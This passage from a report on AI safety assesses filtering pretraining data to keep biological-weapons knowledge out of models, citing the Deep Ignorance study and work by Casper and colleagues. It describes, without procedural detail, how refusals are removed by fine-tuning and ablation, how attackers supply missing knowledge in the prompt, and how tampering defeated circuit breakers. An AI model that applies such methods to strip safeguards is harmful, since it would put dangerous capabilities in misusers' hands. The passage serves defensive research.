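A developer can also filter the pretraining text so that the model has little dangerous knowledge even if its refusals are removed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on knowledge relevant to biological weapons. According to Casper and colleagues, whose review shares an author with that study, filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, and the models withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. For defences added after pretraining, outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps.

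The difference makes sense if the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, because a few examples can teach a model to stop refusing but can't teach it a branch of biology. Casper and colleagues likewise report that, across studies, filtering gives more durable protection when it removes a whole scientific or technical field, and little when it targets a general tendency such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Filtering therefore can't replace protecting refusal in the many cases where an answer needs only common knowledge. The SmolLM2 version trained on filtered and rewritten text, which lost many of its refusals to ablation, fits this pattern.

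Filtering does not always work, even for technical knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss in which it failed, and they suggest that results depend heavily on how developers carry it out. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% as much computation as training, but it discarded many harmless documents. A developer may discover a filtering mistake only after a long training run, and might then have to start again. It is also unclear how to filter subjects such as cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

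An attacker can also provide the missing information in the prompt. The filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included the relevant passage from a textbook or scientific paper. Circuit breakers helped prevent this in the released model, but tampering removed that protection.
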